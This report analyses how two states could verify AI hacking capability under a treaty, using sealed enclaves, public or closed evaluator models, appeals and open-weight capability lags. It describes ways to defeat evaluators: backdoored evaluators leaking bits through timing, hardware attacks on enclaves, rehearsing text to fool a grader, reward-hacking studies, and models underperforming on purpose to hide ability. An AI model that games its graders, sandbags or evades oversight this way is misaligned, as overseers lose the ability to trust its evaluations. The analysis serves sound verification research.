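| What leaves the box each week | Most it can carry in a year |
|---|---|
| "Above" or "below", at a fixed time | 52 bits |
| "Above", "below" or "error", at a fixed time | 82 bits |
| A score from 1 to 10, at a fixed time | 173 bits |
| "Above" or "below", in any minute of the week | 744 bits |

The last row is the largest because a week has 10,080 minutes, and a malicious evaluator could encode a message in which minute it chooses. Duddu and He prevented a similar leak by adding padding after short answers so that every answer took the same time.

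The bound doesn't account for how valuable each bit is. An evaluator with a backdoor could return "above the line" whenever it detected that A was using a certain training method, even if A's model was weak at hacking. B would learn a fact it badly wanted to know, and A would face a false accusation. The bound also covers only the agreed output, so it doesn't limit what leaks through the machine's power consumption or radio emissions, or what someone could learn by breaking the enclave.

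A strict output limit weakens one argument for public weights. If the evaluator can release only 52 bits a year, A has less reason to insist on inspecting it. The parties could seal in five closed models from five countries and take a majority vote, so a false verdict would require three of them to collude. But neither A nor B could test those models freely beforehand or rerun them afterwards.

B also has secrets to protect. By the end of the test, A's model has processed every exercise, so A can't be given the logs or any copy of the model that the evaluator fine-tuned. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) start each session in a fresh enclave with blank memory and no permanent storage. Shumailov and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee a clean start, so operators had to switch the power off and on between jobs.

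Cankaya suggests a check that doesn't depend on the chip's own report. Inspectors fill the machine's entire memory with random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then demand randomly chosen parts back within a very short time. If the machine can return them all, it has no room left for old data. The check takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of servers and hours for their drives. It works only if the inspectors know how much memory the machine really has and can rule out help from another machine.

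### Costs and trials

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed their system for audits in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer can first have an enclave compress the model and certify that the smaller version came from the original. The auditor's code and questions then run against the model in another enclave, which posts the score to a public log along with signed hashes. When someone later uses the model, an enclave attaches to each answer a proof that it came from the model with that score. This last step would help B, which needs to know that the model A deploys is the one that passed.

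Their prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. These are the speeds for models of about that size:

| Method | Speed | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation (cited by Duddu and He) | 1 token in about 5 minutes | 9.5 years |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | 1.84 tokens a second | 6.3 days |
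| GPU without an enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | 202 tokens a second | 1.4 hours |

The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a factor of 48. Most of that factor came from running without a GPU, since the same model on an ordinary processor with no enclave still cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. Duddu and He cite benchmarks showing an overhead of under 7%. Cost is therefore no longer a serious objection for a model that fits on one chip. Leading models need many linked GPUs, and Gloria Z notes that researchers have yet to test these verification schemes at that scale.

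The first trial between organisations took place in 2024, when the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher could write the test code using mock versions of the model and the questions. Both organisations then read and approved the code, and an H100 enclave ran it on the real model and questions. For this trial, the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for secret files.

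The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants, all on the same call, spent the rest agreeing on what to run. These were friendly organisations approving a five-row test, so A and B should expect to negotiate for much longer over an agent.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a trial with real secrets in August 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered unreleased prompts from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the industry group MLCommons. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations. The Gemini trial shows that two parties can keep secrets from each other during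 a test, but it used prepared prompts, so it doesn't show that an AI agent can conduct the test.

*Double Blind Evals*, a November 2026 paper on the method, points out that the enclave's host can still turn it off. This matters little between companies, but if A hosted the enclave under an international agreement, it could cut the power whenever a test was going badly. A and B would therefore have to agree in advance how to count an interrupted test.

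### When the owner of the building is the adversary

These trials used commercial chips in commercial data centres. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this setup sufficient for ordinary commercial models but not for state secrets, because these enclaves were not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

An attacker with modest resources can break secure enclaves. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers. The attacker takes control of the operating system and puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot. Together, these steps take about three minutes. According to SecurityWeek, the device can be built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000. Researchers at KU Leuven spent less than 50 euros building a device that attacks older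 memory.

The TEE.fail attack exploits the way the processor encrypts its memory. The same data at the same memory address produces the same encrypted text each time, and Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that an attacker can use this to build a dictionary from encrypted text to plain text. Schneier acknowledges that such attacks need physical access, but adds that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly that. If the test took place in A's data centre, A's engineers would have physical access.

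With that access, A could read B's exercises. It could also forge the verdict, because anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign attestations for software that never ran. Gloria Z considers the keys the hardest part of the problem. Chip manufacturers create and certify the keys, and the main manufacturers, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are all American. If A were the United States, B would have to trust these companies never to help their own government.

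Schnabl and colleagues point out that if the test ran on several manufacturers' chips, each party could rely on the attestation it trusted most, which would make forgery harder. But the secrets would be on every machine, so breaking any one enclave would expose them.

Harack proposes a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee, much like Scher and Thiergart's mutually trusted data centre. A's own computers would record hashes of their work as they ran, and the neutral site would later check the files A handed over against those hashes. Guards from both states would watch the racks, so nobody would get three minutes of unsupervised access to a memory slot. Someone could still tamper with the chips before they arrived.

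### Letting each side use its own chips

Tampering at the factory can be almost impossible to find. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. Even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change, because the chip has no extra components and its layout stays the same. After three decades of work on information barriers, nuclear inspectors still have no accepted way to prove that a complex electronic device is free of such tampering.

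Cankaya therefore recommends giving up the search for a chip that both states trust. A and B would each bring their own computers, from separate suppliers, to a small sealed site at A's premises, possibly no bigger than three server racks. Both sets would run the same evaluator on the same evidence, and a verdict would leave the site only if the two results were identical.

B's computer could still send out more than the verdict. Cankaya proposes sending the result along an optical fibre fitted with a splitter, a part with no electronics that both sides can inspect. The splitter gives A a copy of the signal, which A compares with the result from its own computer. A's equipment then retransmits the message, which removes anything hidden in the timing or wavelength of the light. A second splitter lets B confirm that A passed the message on unchanged. Each side needs to trust only its own computer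 and some simple optical parts.

This arrangement suits an evaluator that both sides already have. Each side loads its own copy and checks the hash. If the arithmetic is reproducible, any difference between the results points to a fault or cheating. With a closed evaluator, the owner would have to put its weights on the other side's computer so that the other side could recompute the result.

A's own model is harder to handle. If B's computer only rereads the logs, B has to trust A's claim that they came from the model under test. To repeat the whole test, B's computer has to run A's model too, which means loading A's most valuable file onto hardware that A doesn't trust. That computer could never leave the site. A might insist on destroying it, since wiping the memory might miss storage that B has hidden.

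The parties also need rules for handling mismatches. A mismatch could come from a stray error or from a computer that B had programmed to disagree whenever it found something interesting, which would give B one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many faults are acceptable before they start an investigation. The design is still only a proposal, and it needs reproducible arithmetic, which nobody has yet demonstrated for a leading model on two countries' chips.

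### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation proves that a particular file ran on particular data. The enclave will still sign wrong verdicts if the evaluator is poor or has a backdoor. A and B would have to test the evaluator's judgement separately, for instance by running it on models whose abilities they already know.

Sealed hardware also cannot show that the evaluator received the right evidence. A could submit the model it intends to deploy but leave out the software tools that its hackers use with the model. The hash would match, but the evaluator would underestimate what A could do. Some questions also cannot be answered from the submitted files. For example, an evaluator asked how A divides work among its computers might need records that nobody thought to include.

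A could also run a different model on other machines. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of that computing power went unaccounted for, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, even if every attestation from the other 99% were genuine. That is enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

Harack's recorded hashes would stop A from swapping files later, but only on the computers that record them. B would therefore still need to send people into A's data centres. The plan for the auditor in a box has human inspectors return from time to time to check that the box is still connected to the real systems and to look for questions the audit should cover.

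## When the inspected state has its own copy of the evaluator

If the evaluator is public, A can run it at home on whatever it plans to submit, revise the material each time it fails, and bring to the test site only a version that passes. *Auditor in a box*, the post that introduced the prototype of that name, acknowledges that this is a major difficulty. Writing text that misleads a model usually takes practice, and a state that has the weights can practise in private until it is confident of success.

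Suppose a document from A should fail, but one wording in a hundred would get past the evaluator. If A has to submit a wording untested, its chance of passing is 1%. If A can first try 500 unrelated wordings at home, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and A submits that one. The owner of a closed model would see the failed attempts and could cut A off. Reproducible arithmetic, which lets B rerun a verdict, also helps A, because A will get the same result at the site as at home unless some other part of the test is secret.

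One reader of the post preferred an evaluator with secret weights, because it would be much harder to optimise against. The reader argued that it may be enough for the inspector to trust the model, since a narrow output limits what the model could leak about the inspected party.

That could work for a regulator and a company, since the company has to accept the regulator's decision, but A doesn't have to accept B's. If B's closed model put A "above the line", A could call the verdict rigged, and B couldn't prove otherwise without handing over the weights. B would also rely on the weights staying secret. If A stole them, it could rehearse as before, and B might never know.

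### Looking for the key

Baker and colleagues describe the dispute as one between security through transparency and security through obscurity. If the details of a verification method are public, both sides can stress-test it and come to trust it. But the inspected state can also look for weaknesses in it, which matters most when the designers haven't had time to fix them. Baker and colleagues think the best approach may be to have the public vet some details and keep others confidential, so that a violator has to worry about checks it doesn't know about. When they consider using an AI model to inspect a state's data, they treat the model's weights as something to protect from theft.

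Taylor (2026), who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST, argues for transparency in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Taylor considers the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade, and replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect US federal systems are public, and people trust NIST's newest encryption standards because the agency developed them in the open.

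Ciphers can be public because their users keep a separate key secret. The common cipher AES has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try, and if a key leaks, the user can pick another without changing the cipher. An evaluator model has no such key, so anyone with the weights, the agreed prompt and the evidence has everything that determines the verdict.

A and B could add a secret, such as the test questions or the choice of model. It would be weaker than a cipher key, because practice on similar questions helps even someone who doesn't know the real ones, whereas a nearly correct guess at a key is worthless.

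The analogy's deeper problem is that public attempts to mislead language models keep succeeding, whereas decades of public attempts to break AES have failed. Those failures are why experts trust AES, and a secret key wouldn't protect a cipher with a known shortcut. Publishing the evaluator would help researchers find its faults, but A and B would have to agree on every repair, and A might prefer to keep a fault it had learned to exploit.

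Taylor's own proposal would keep a classified US benchmark of hacking ability and add a public tier of tests to it.

### How far practice can mislead a grader

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when a model is trained against a grader. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, answered school maths problems and graded its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Separately, Zhou counted how many answers were right by checking them against the true solutions, and did not use this check in training.

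After two rounds, the grader accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. This inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, which suggests that the grader caused it. Models that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Meta's Llama accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and Google's Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76%.

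These exact rates wouldn't apply to a treaty's evaluator. The models were small, and Zhou kept them from reasoning at length so they would make many mistakes. When they could reason, they got most problems right, and the gap between accepted and correct answers shrank to between 9 and 13 percentage points. Zhou shows that this gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. For a treaty, this suggests that rehearsal would help most when a state's honest submissions would usually fail.

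A stronger grader isn't necessarily safer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had one model write short programs and used Claude Opus 4.8 to help score them, starting each new batch from the best of the last. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored well but failed tests not used in selection. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader, only 4 of 96 did. Graders built for safety testing can also struggle with unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that one such grader's accuracy fell as low as 45% on one model's answers and reached only 58% on another's.

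One defence works without secrecy. The grader has to write down its own answer before it uses the one it is grading, and it accepts only a match. In Zhou's experiment, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when the grader was only told to recompute the answer. On Gozel's task, it eliminated high scores for bad programs in both runs.

But the defence made things worse on a second task, where the grader's own solution was wrong. The number of bad programs with high scores rose from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75. Gozel found that a simple trial could predict this, in which the grader attempts the task and its answer is marked against hidden tests. A public evaluator has an advantage here because A and B could each run that trial on every type of question they planned to use. The defence also needs a question with a definite answer, so it would be hard to apply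 when the evaluator has to decide whether a state's safety measures are adequate.

### Documents and practice networks

How much A gains from rehearsal depends on what settles the result:

| The evaluator's task | What settles the result | How much rehearsal helps |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A's description of its safety measures | The evaluator's opinion of text that A wrote | A great deal |
| Explain from the logs why a hacking attempt failed | The evaluator's opinion of text that A's model wrote, plus machine records | Considerably |
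| Establish whether A's model took control of the practice network | The network's own records | Little |
| Check a formal mathematical proof | A proof-checking program | Hardly at all |

Scientific peer review is a good parallel for the first row, because authors describe their own work and some reviewers now use AI to assess it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of 100 papers. The AI reviewer's score rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the 80 papers that conferences had rejected. Some of the gains carried over to reviewing models that Li and colleagues had not used while rewording, so keeping an evaluator secret would only partly protect it.

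In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised the presentation of whole papers while keeping the methods, data and results fixed. Across three AI reviewers, scores rose by at least one point out of ten in 75.1% of cases, and the average gain was 1.21. Yang and colleagues had no access to the reviewers' weights, but they could submit as many revisions as they liked. Keeping the evaluator's weights private would therefore achieve little if A could still query it freely.

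*BadScientist* (2025) reports a different failure, in which AI reviewers often noticed integrity problems in fabricated papers but recommended acceptance anyway. A treaty could guard against this by listing the problems that require a failing result and having ordinary code apply the rule. The evaluator would then report problems without weighing them against a good impression.

Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme. Taylor mentions ten open problems that an OpenAI model solved with machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can verify in minutes. Having a copy of the checker doesn't help someone get a false proof accepted, because a sound checker rejects false proofs however they are presented.

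The cyber test is closer to a proof than to peer review. If A's model takes control of the practice network, the network's records show it, and nothing A writes can change that. If the model fails to take control, the result is less conclusive, because A could have used its own copy of the evaluator to learn what the evaluator usually tries and trained the model to hide its ability.

### Secret questions and random draws

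The simplest addition is a set of unpublished questions. A would know how the evaluator works but not which questions B would ask. Hidden tests helped in Gozel, where they caught bad programs that had passed every visible test. But the hidden questions have to catch failures that the public ones miss. In Gozel, a hidden test counts as useful only if some wrong program fails it after passing all the visible tests.

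The drawback is that A can't check beforehand whether the questions are fair. Two of Gozel's hidden tests required things that the task description never mentioned. This didn't change which programs Gozel counted as bad, but in a treaty a mistake like that could cause a diplomatic dispute. B could give A a hash of the questions before the test and publish the questions after retiring them. A could then check that B hadn't changed the questions and complain about unfair ones, though only after the verdict. B would also have to keep writing new questions.

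Random sampling barely reduces inspectability. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the inspected state first hands over signed hashes of its records. The inspectors can later demand a random subset of the records, which the state must enter into a secure environment. If both sides contribute to the random numbers, each can verify that the draw was fair.

This stops A from submitting only its best documents, or rewriting them once it knows which ones B will read, but A can still polish every document in advance. Li and colleagues put the cost of rewording an abstract at about a dollar, so rewording 10,000 documents would cost a state only around $10,000. Sampling works better if A has to sign each record when creating it, since that leaves less time for revisions.

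### Choosing the model late or changing it in private

The auditor in a box proposal suggests approving several public models and picking one at random when the test begins. A would then have to prepare material that misled all of them. Every model would still be open to inspection, but A and B would have to examine, for example, five models instead of one. A backdoor in any of them would matter if that model were picked.

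The protection also depends on the models having different weaknesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same questions about how pairs of sentences relate, and measured how often they made the same mistakes. The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

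Kohli studied ordinary mistakes, whereas A would be trying to cause mistakes. Zhou's results suggest that errors caused on purpose also carry over from one model to another. Even when a wrong answer had to convince three models from different families, 55% got through. Using models from different companies may not help much either, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same one. Before relying on a late draw, A and B would need to measure how often material that misleads one candidate also misleads the others.

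B could instead fine-tune the public model on its own data and keep the new weights secret. This option would let A inspect the least. The hash of B's version wouldn't match any file A has, so A would again face a closed evaluator, although it would know which public model B had started from. The benefit might also be small, because if errors carry over between models from different companies, a lightly altered copy probably shares most of the original's weaknesses.

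*Auditor in a box* describes a milder version, in which the main evaluator stays public and each side puts a private filter in front of it to detect attempts to mislead it. Neither side can inspect the other's filter or practise against it. The filters can only read the material and return a very small output, so a malicious one could leak little. A would still have to accept that B's filter could raise an alarm for reasons A couldn't examine. The treaty could limit the damage by letting an alarm trigger only a second look, not a verdict.

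### Human review

Human reviewers could check a random sample of the evaluator's work, or only the doubtful cases. But nobody can rerun a reviewer's judgement, and reviewers remember the secrets they read. Having them review only a few cases limits how many secrets they see, but it also gives them fewer chances to catch a submission that the state has rehearsed on its own copy of the evaluator.

The evaluator's mistakes can also influence the reviewers. Li and colleagues found that inflated AI reviews could shift some editorial recommendations from rejection towards acceptance. Reviewers should therefore judge the original evidence before they see the evaluator's assessment.

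### Appeals and the public ledger

The evaluator will sometimes flag an honest state for a violation. The auditor in a box therefore includes an appeals process, which assumes that if an accusation is wrong, some piece of evidence must show why. The accused party has a set period to either make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that triggered the alarm, or propose a second question whose answer clears it. That answer might establish that what looks like a public figure's name is really the name of an internal product. The box evaluates the appeal under instructions that both sides have signed, so the evidence stays secret.

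The paper argues that a good appeals process allows a more sensitive evaluator, since honest parties can clear up the extra false alarms. This would make rehearsal harder. Appeals may work less well for hacking ability than for a misread name. If the evaluator reports that it got A's model to break into the network, the logs can confirm or refute it. If it only flags the model as possibly hiding its ability, A may have no evidence to disprove this. Appeals also don't correct false passes, because A has no reason to contest one and B can't see the evidence.

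A dishonest state could use repeated appeals to search for a change that gets a rejected query approved. The design therefore includes a public ledger that nobody can edit, listing every rejected query and every appeal, with a few words describing each successful correction. An honest party's record should show an occasional correction that worked the first time, while a party that kept probing would leave a long list of rejections.

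The descriptions would weaken the limit on what leaves the box. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits (5 × log₂(10,000)), more than a year of weekly "above" or "below" verdicts. A and B could replace the descriptions with one choice from a fixed list of sixteen reasons, which would carry only 4 bits per appeal.

Nobody who actually wanted to defeat the prototype has tested it yet. The ledger's main weakness is that it records only what happens at the box. Because the weights are public, a state could make its failed attempts at home on its own copy of the evaluator, and its entry in the ledger would look just like an honest state's single correction.

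## How far open-weight models trail, and whether a weaker model can test a stronger one

If A and B chose an open-weight evaluator today, it would probably be weaker than the models they most wanted to test. The best closed models are more capable than any model the public can download, and an agreement on advanced AI would apply to those closed models first.

### How researchers measure the lag

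Researchers usually describe the gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

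Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A state that refused to use a Chinese evaluator would therefore give up about three months of progress.

The lag grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it is now 93 days behind because no better open-weight model has come out since. If A and B adopted it now and were still using it in December 2027, it would be 458 days behind, or about fifteen months. They would have to replace their evaluator regularly and examine each replacement before trusting it.

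Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over time instead, and found an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and treats the closed model as not significantly better if the open one beats it in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

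Other estimates use narrower tests. Mozilla fitted a trend to the length of the software tasks that models can complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking, software, science and maths. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result.

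| Source | Open-weight model and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best model on each day, general index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Trend in length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
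| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long attacks on practice networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and dates, and partly because they use different rules, such as Epoch AI's 5%. Estimates for a single model also vary with the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short hacking exercises. But on AISI's practice network, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best hacking model of its time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall.

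Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and Epoch AI says this is plausibly because developers can tune a model for public tests. For example, Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did worse when CAISI tried it on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2's programs passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and CAISI put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6. On a public set of competition maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but almost any recent model would score close to the frontier on a test that easy.

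The figures that show open-weight models further behind are probably the better guide for a shared evaluator, because it would work for days at a time on unpublished material.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles, because one company finds a new method and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. This explanation fits both trends. Open models have taken half as long to catch up in each cycle as in the one before.

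If that is right, the evaluator will be furthest behind just after a breakthrough, when A and B would most want a test. AISI gives a similar warning. Its estimated gap of 4–7 months is based on comparing open models with closed ones released up to February 2026. Two models released that April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, still hadn't matched them. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks about known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so on 20.

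### Why a treaty would face a larger gap

Every figure in the table compares open models with closed models that somebody could test. Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public results, and notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. For instance, its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and without a score. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

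A treaty would cover those private models. In the cyber agreement, A must submit its model before deploying it, so the subject model is newer than any in the published comparisons. If A spends three months on internal use and safety work before submitting the model, the two states took three months to examine and approve the evaluator, and the public lag is three months, then the evaluator is about nine months behind its subject.

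The limit itself also poses a problem, because it would make little sense for A and B to ban a level of hacking ability that anyone can already download. A useful limit therefore has to be set above the ability of the best open-weight model, and an evaluator built on that model will always be weaker than the models it is meant to detect. The parties could fine-tune it for the job, but publishing the result would release the ability they had agreed to restrict.

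### From months to task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one way to convert a lag in months into a difference in what models can do. METR times human experts on a set of software, machine-learning and hacking tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

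Mozilla estimates that this horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The 5.5 is the relevant number, because the question is how far closed models move during the lag:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours (12 / 1.74).

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

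| Lag | Horizon facing a 12-hour model, if doubling takes 5.5 months | If doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4.4 months | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 6.5 months | 5.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 10 months | 3.4 hours | 1.7 hours |

These numbers are all rough. If the horizons of open models really doubled every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5, the gap would close in about eleven months, which seems too optimistic. METR's record of updates through May 2026 shows no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025, so Mozilla had little recent data on open models. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, which lowered some horizons by up to 20%.

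A model can also solve some tasks longer than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. An evaluator with a 7-hour horizon would solve many 12-hour tasks, but A and B would need to find out whether it could test a model with a 12-hour horizon.

### Which parts of a test need a strong evaluator

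"Testing" covers several jobs, and some of them need hardly any ability.

| Job | Ability the evaluator needs, compared with the subject model |
|---|---|
| Run a fixed test | Very little |
| Grade answers | Very little if a program can check the result, otherwise close to the subject's |
| Design new tests | Much less than the subject's, if the test comes with its own answer |
| Elicit full ability | Enough to see why the subject failed, or less if the evaluator can retrain it |
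| Notice deliberate underperformance | Perhaps as much as the subject's, if the evaluator sees only its answers |

An evaluator several years behind the frontier could do much of the work of running a fixed test, because that work is mostly administration. METR has the model being tested attempt every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, though breakdowns often force restarts. The whole process, including model setup and human review of suspicious runs, takes at least one or two weeks.

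#### Grading

Kimi K3 stopped at step 17 of 32 in the practice network "The Last Ones". A program can count the steps a model completes, but AISI points out that the count can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. A would treat these two failures very differently, since it might fix poor planning in a week with better software around the model. To tell which one occurred, the evaluator has to understand the attack at the point where it stopped.

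The marking can also be wrong. METR (2026) changed or removed some of its own tasks, in some cases because the scoring had errors.

In a treaty, some of these errors would help a party that cheats. If correct answers are marked wrong, a strong model looks weaker than it is, which is what A wants, so A would not report the error. The evaluator would have to identify, without A's help, answers that might have been wrongly rejected, and then determine whether they were correct. A weaker model can do that if the answer can be checked directly, such as by substituting numbers into an equation or running a program. Otherwise it has to follow an argument that it might not have been able to produce.

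#### Designing tests

Human testers are already struggling to keep up. In the same revision, METR increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May 2026, it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set.

An evaluator does not need to be able to solve a task to set it, which helps a weaker model test a stronger one. In PortBench, the original program supplies the right answers, so the tester only has to compare the two versions' behavior. The Chrome tasks start from flaws that people have already found and fixed. An evaluator could create more such tests by taking old security fixes and asking the subject model to attack the unpatched software. Testing whether a model can discover an entirely new kind of attack is harder, because no solution exists to compare with.

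#### Elicitation

Small details in a prompt can change a model's score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a short instruction, published by Z.AI, that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, the model's maths scores were 5–10% lower. In a treaty test, A would have a strong incentive to keep its best instructions secret, and the evaluator would have to find equivalents.

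An evaluator can sometimes find an ability simply by repeating a test, which costs money but requires no insight. Kimi K3 completed the whole practice network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, an evaluator that tried only once would have had a 90% chance of missing the ability. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 65% for ten tries and 90% for twenty-two.

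It is less useful when the subject fails in the same place every time. GLM-5.2 tended to stall at step 11. A skilled human tester would study the logs, guess what was missing, and supply a better tool or a hint. METR does something similar before its main runs, using a small set of practice tasks to choose the software around the model and fix avoidable failures. A 7-hour evaluator might be too weak for this part of elicitation.

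Open-weight models may soon be strong enough to test frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind the frontier but could still do the kind of specialist work an evaluator would need to follow.

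### Experiments with weaker overseers

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight: getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats it as a contest between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and gives both players Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Under the usual Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score is

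1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

so a player 400 points behind can expect to win about 9% of the time.

Engels rated models separately for general ability and for each oversight game, because a smarter model doesn't improve equally at every game. Performance is flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then climbs, then levels off once the game is easy. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded in these shares of cases:

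| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. The high figure for debate suggests that the design of the contest matters as much as the capability gap. But A's model wouldn't be debating. If it were underperforming on purpose, the evaluator would be more like the overseer in Mafia or Backdoor Code, where the other side is hiding something.

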